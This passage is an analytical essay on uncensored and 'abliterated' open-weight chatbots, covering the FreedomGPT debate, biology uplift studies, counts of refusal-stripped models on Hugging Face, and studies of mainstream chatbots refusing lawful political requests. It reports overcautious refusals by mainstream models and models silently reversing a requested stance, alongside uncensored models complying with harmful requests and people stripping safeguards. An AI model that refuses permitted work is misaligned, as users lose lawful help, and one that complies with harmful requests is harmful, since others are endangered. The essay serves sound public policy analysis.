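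People who hear that a chatbot is uncensored will want to see how it handles an outrageous request. One Techzim reader called FreedomGPT "a great opportunity to ask disturbing things" as soon as he heard of it, and Sengere agreed. Age of AI had encouraged this kind of attention in its launch release, where it invited journalists, researchers and enthusiasts to explore what the beta could do and "share their thoughts".

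## The dispute over unfiltered open models and the evidence since

By the summer of 2023, the argument about chatbots without safeguards had grown well beyond FreedomGPT. In the New York Times article *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech*, Thompson (2023) mentioned FreedomGPT and GPT4All as part of a wave of chatbots from small teams and volunteers. Most of these developers, like Age of AI, had started with a language model someone else had trained.

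### Developers with little to lose

The worry was that small developers did not face the pressures that restrain large companies such as Google and OpenAI, which have reputations and investors to protect. A volunteer has much less to lose, and may not have the money to fix a dangerous chatbot even if willing. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Thompson that the concern was "completely legitimate". He asked what solution would suit a society that prizes free speech, but did not call for a ban.

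The Times tested two of the new chatbots, including WizardLM-Uncensored. Eric Hartford, a programmer whom Microsoft had laid off, made it by weakening an existing model's learned refusals. That went further than FreedomGPT, whose makers only left out an output filter. WizardLM-Uncensored declined to explain how to build a bomb, but it suggested several ways of harming people and gave detailed instructions for using drugs. ChatGPT refused similar requests. The Times didn't publish any counts, but none of the articles about FreedomGPT reported a comparison like this.

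The other chatbot, Open Assistant, was the work of 13,500 volunteers. When it came out, it answered a question about Covid-19 vaccines by accusing drug companies of caring only about money. Its later answers were closer to the medical consensus. It also suggested that a lump on the neck might need a biopsy, criticised Joe Biden's record and wrote a seduction scene that ChatGPT would not write. Only the vaccine answer is clearly bad. The others are poor examples of danger because adults may reasonably want them.

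The point about reputation is correct but incomplete, because some developers want to be known for having no restraint. Arrow was pleased that FreedomGPT had infuriated people, and scandal is good publicity for a product sold as uncensored. Not all the small developers were short of money, either. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* reported that Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture firms in Silicon Valley, had paid for the computing behind Hartford's next project.

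Open Assistant's volunteer developers built a safety system, but according to Andreas Köpf, a co-founder, early tests showed that it blocked answers to legitimate questions. Other volunteers objected to any limits.

### The senators' letter

In their June 2023 letter to Meta about LLaMA, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley cited Alpaca as a warning, saying that Stanford took it down soon after release because it gave incorrect and troubling answers. FreedomGPT would have been a better example of what worried them, because Stanford could shut down only its own demo, not the copies other people were running.

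The senators mainly argued that a company can update a chatbot on its own servers when people abuse it, whereas a model that people have downloaded stays available to criminals. Their example of misuse was a note from someone pretending to be the reader's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to write but LLaMA wrote. They also conceded much to the other side, including that open models let more experts find flaws and that closed ones could entrench a few large firms.

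In VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the letter a "nasty gram" and an example of the politics of intimidation. He said open source was an easy target because officials find it hard to control and some companies would like a competitor to disappear. That may explain the attacks on open models, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

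If the letter was meant to intimidate Meta, it failed. The following week, VentureBeat published *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*, and Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use in July.

### Knives, lighters and fake news

Hartford argued that users are responsible for what they do with a model, just as they are with a knife, a car or a lighter. This is a reasonable account of who is to blame after harm occurs. But societies also try to prevent harm by setting safety standards for cars and restricting who may drive them, so the comparison doesn't show that the maker of a tool has no duties.

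He also thought that nobody could stop such models, just as nobody could have stopped the printing press. He told Thompson that people might at most have delayed the press by "another decade or two". That is a large concession, because ten years would be a long time to prepare for a dangerous technology.

Hartford's best argument was about who should choose the restrictions. "I do not oppose alignment," he told 404 Media, using the field's word for training a model to behave as its developers intend. He wanted each service provider to add its own restrictions, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could run different chatbots on the same model. Arrow had similarly accepted guardrails for children and for work. This arrangement makes sense when there is a provider, but people who run models locally don't have one and can leave the restrictions out.

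Yannic Kilcher, a co-founder of Open Assistant, argued that the harm in fake news comes from distributing it. He said he could keep 10,000 fake articles on his hard drive and nobody would care. This is mostly right for propaganda, although making it easier to write gives platforms more to check. The argument doesn't work for dangerous instructions, because the person who asks for them may also use them. It also doesn't work for fraudulent letters, which can do damage with only one reader.

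Defenders of open models also had a better case for transparency than the one Age of AI made. Abeba Birhane, who studies racist and sexist bias in training data, told 404 Media that open datasets and the models trained on them may be bad, but researchers can at least examine them, whereas it is difficult to know how bad OpenAI's systems are. Her argument supports publishing models and their data for study, but not necessarily offering them to the public as a chatbot that will answer anything.

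### The library argument

Another common defence is that a chatbot only repeats what people could find in a library or on the web. This raises the question of marginal risk, meaning the harm a tool makes possible beyond what existing means allow. If a book gives the same instructions, a chatbot that repeats them adds very little risk, even if its answer looks shocking.

The argument is strongest for plain facts and weaker for work that a model does on the user's behalf. Anyone can write a letter pretending to be somebody's son, but a language model saves a lot of effort for a fraudster who wants a thousand such letters, each fitted to a different victim. Unlike a library book, a model can also encourage its user. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026), the terrorism researcher Samuel Hunter described altered models cheerfully praising a user's idea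 of making a bomb, and worried about the effect on somebody with no other social contact.

The direct way to measure marginal risk is to give some people a model and others only web search, then compare their results. Two biology experiments from February 2026 did this, though neither used an open model with its refusals removed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual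 tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

So few people succeeded that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The models ran without safety classifiers, a kind of filter, but presumably kept their learned refusals. They were therefore "uncensored" in roughly Age of AI's sense, though far more capable than FreedomGPT.

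Novices gained much more from AI when working at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The study was small, with ten people answering the written questions and 47 working on longer problems that involved programming. Together, the two studies suggest that AI helps beginners much more with knowing what to do than with doing it by hand.

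Zhang and colleagues also complicate the case against unfiltered models. Their participants used mainstream models with safeguards, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. An unfiltered model may therefore be a large improvement over web search but a much smaller one over ChatGPT. Part of the remaining difference is that a company can notice a suspicious ChatGPT user and close the account.

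The marginal risk from FreedomGPT's dangerous instructions was probably very small, because its model was weak and made things up. Nobody seems to have measured that risk, and the experiments on much stronger models can't show how large it was.

### Counting the models

People can now remove a model's learned refusals cheaply and without much expertise. On Hugging Face, NPR counted more than 6,000 "abliterated" models (one type with the refusals removed), up from about 600 in 2024.

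*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models and cybercrime, gives a broader count. Hugging Face hosted over 700,000 models, too many to install and test, so the researchers worked from the models' descriptions. They collected 17,104 candidates, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored", and mapped which models and training datasets each had come from. They then trained a program on models they had labelled and used it to classify the rest. It identified 11,598 as uncensored.

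To check the result, the researchers sent 55 harmful requests to each of 84 uncensored models and 22 models with safeguards. The uncensored models complied 69% of the time and the others 23%. Even uncensored models often refuse, so Age of AI's promise of a chatbot that would answer anything looks no more realistic for FreedomGPT's successors.

The total of 11,598 is easy to misread because about three quarters are compressed copies of other models, like the shrunken Alpaca file that FreedomGPT used. Lin and colleagues also counted models that had never been trained to refuse, and so had no refusals to remove. The most downloaded model on their list, Mistral-7B, is one of these, and many of its nearly 20 million downloads must have been for ordinary purposes. NPR's count of 6,000 probably includes many copies too.

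Hugging Face gained 42 new models of this kind in April 2023, just after FreedomGPT's launch, and 872 in March 2025. Even if most are copies, far more people are making and sharing them than in 2023.

### Who uses them, and for what

Lin and colleagues then examined websites advertising uncensored AI and confirmed that 52 used at least one of these models. Of the 52 sites, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. About half used a model commercially although its licence prohibited this, much as FreedomGPT did with Alpaca.

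They also found 229 open-source applications on GitHub. Most had harmless purposes, but one, HitlerGPT, was built to imitate Hitler, whom FreedomGPT had praised when asked. Its developer had trained a small model on Hitler's speeches, books and letters, and the application answered nearly all of 192 hateful prompts.

The evidence for serious crime is thinner than the study's title suggests. Lin and colleagues classified sexual role-play as cybercrime, although much of it is legal between adults and a chatbot. Some of it is plainly harmful, since reporters had found that one such service, Muah.AI, hosted prompts describing child sexual abuse. But only 32 of the 16,106 listings the researchers searched from three underground forums involved uncensored models. The study documents supply and advertising, but not how many people became victims.

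Individual cases are harder to verify. NPR reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower, though this may have been an empty boast. NPR also reported that a cybercrime forum user who wanted AI to make scam calls asked how to get around its guardrails, and another user recommended a tool for removing them. NPR did not report that this led to any calls.

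Nobody can count such cases, because no company sees what people do with a local model. Cases come to light mainly when users talk about them or investigators search their computers. Misuse of mainstream chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude is easier to discover because companies can inspect the conversations, so comparing known cases would make unfiltered models look safer than they are. Local use also hides harmless conversations, which may be the great majority.

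### When mainstream chatbots refuse lawful speech

Newer evidence also supports the complaint that made FreedomGPT appealing. The Future of Free Speech's *New Report* (2025) describes tests of eight chatbots by a think tank at Vanderbilt University. Researchers used more than 500 prompts asking for arguments and social media posts that took particular sides on sensitive but lawful subjects. Refusals had declined since 2024 but remained uneven. When asked for posts opposing a view, some models supported it 22% of the time without saying they had reversed the task. Removing filters or refusals would not fix this, because the model hasn't refused.

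Grok was the most willing to engage. Models from two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, were the most restrictive, even though both companies publish their models' weights. So a model that anyone can download may still be one that won't discuss politics. But people can alter an open-weight model to change this, which they can't do with a closed one.

In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, published a study of ten commercial models. According to the Associated Press, quoted in Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern*, the board posed as a user in Australia and asked for material such as pamphlets and limericks criticizing governments. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse requests about governments that restrict criticism, such as China's and Saudi Arabia's, as requests about governments like Japan's and Britain's. The board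 couldn't determine why, but companies may have been weighing legal risks, or the training data may have biased the models.

Hartford and Arrow were therefore right that mainstream chatbots refuse some requests they should answer. The obvious remedy is for companies to stop refusing lawful political requests. Neither study gives a reason for a chatbot to help with bombs or fraud, and a developer could easily let a chatbot write a limerick about a king without letting it help with either.

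### A much smaller gap

In 2023 defenders could point out that open models were not very good. FreedomGPT ran on seven billion weights, and Open Assistant couldn't quite match ChatGPT. That argument mostly no longer holds. *Media Monitor* (2026), an October summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that the top eight models on one leaderboard were all closed, but open models trailed by only a few months. The best open models are very likely stronger than the mid-2025 models in the two biology experiments, so those results may already be too reassuring.

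The strongest open models generally need much more memory than a laptop has. Running one requires buying or renting expensive hardware, and renting gives up some of the privacy of running locally. Models that fit on a laptop are weaker, though still much better than Alpaca.

Governments and large companies have also joined the argument. According to *Media Monitor*, MIT Technology Review also covered a report in which Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. The startup Abliteration stripped many safeguards from the same model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models. Both companies have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run both open and closed models.

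Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told the magazine that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. This argument is stronger than the library argument because it holds even if the models are dangerous. Both this argument and the worry about misuse get stronger as models improve.

### Remedies and their costs

One approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. NPR cites early research in which leaving out material about biological weapons reduced harmful answers. Users can't restore missing knowledge as easily as they can remove refusals. However, the same knowledge can be useful in medicine. The method also does little against fraud, because a model that can write ordinary letters can also write dishonest ones.

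Developers could also test models for dangerous abilities before release, as the International AI Safety Report recommends. This is sensible for a company with a safety team but harder for volunteers. Testing would not have affected FreedomGPT unless Age of AI had been willing to act on the results.

Lin and colleagues want sites such as Hugging Face to search for uncensored models themselves instead of waiting for users to report them. But a third of the models they found were already on other sites. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes a tool for removing refusals, told NPR he is preparing for takedowns so the tool stays available. A strict search would also catch legitimate work. The researchers' own program wrongly labelled one of Meta's safety-trained models as uncensored, and a site that removed everything on their list would lose Mistral-7B. Security researchers and police also have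 uses for models without guardrails.

Lin and colleagues also suggest that cloud services vet the data customers use to train models. This could catch some people deliberately building harmful chatbots, but the services would have to inspect private data, and Age of AI had promised privacy to customers including hospitals and law firms.

Governments could restrict exports. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but that developers lose control once they publish the weights. An American rule against publishing them would probably not stop a Chinese company from releasing the next GLM, and it would hold back the American open models that Huang wants. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), written for the United Nations' disarmament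 research institute, warns that policy has not kept pace with the spread of open models among malicious groups. Any new rule will apply to new releases, but the models people have already downloaded will keep working.
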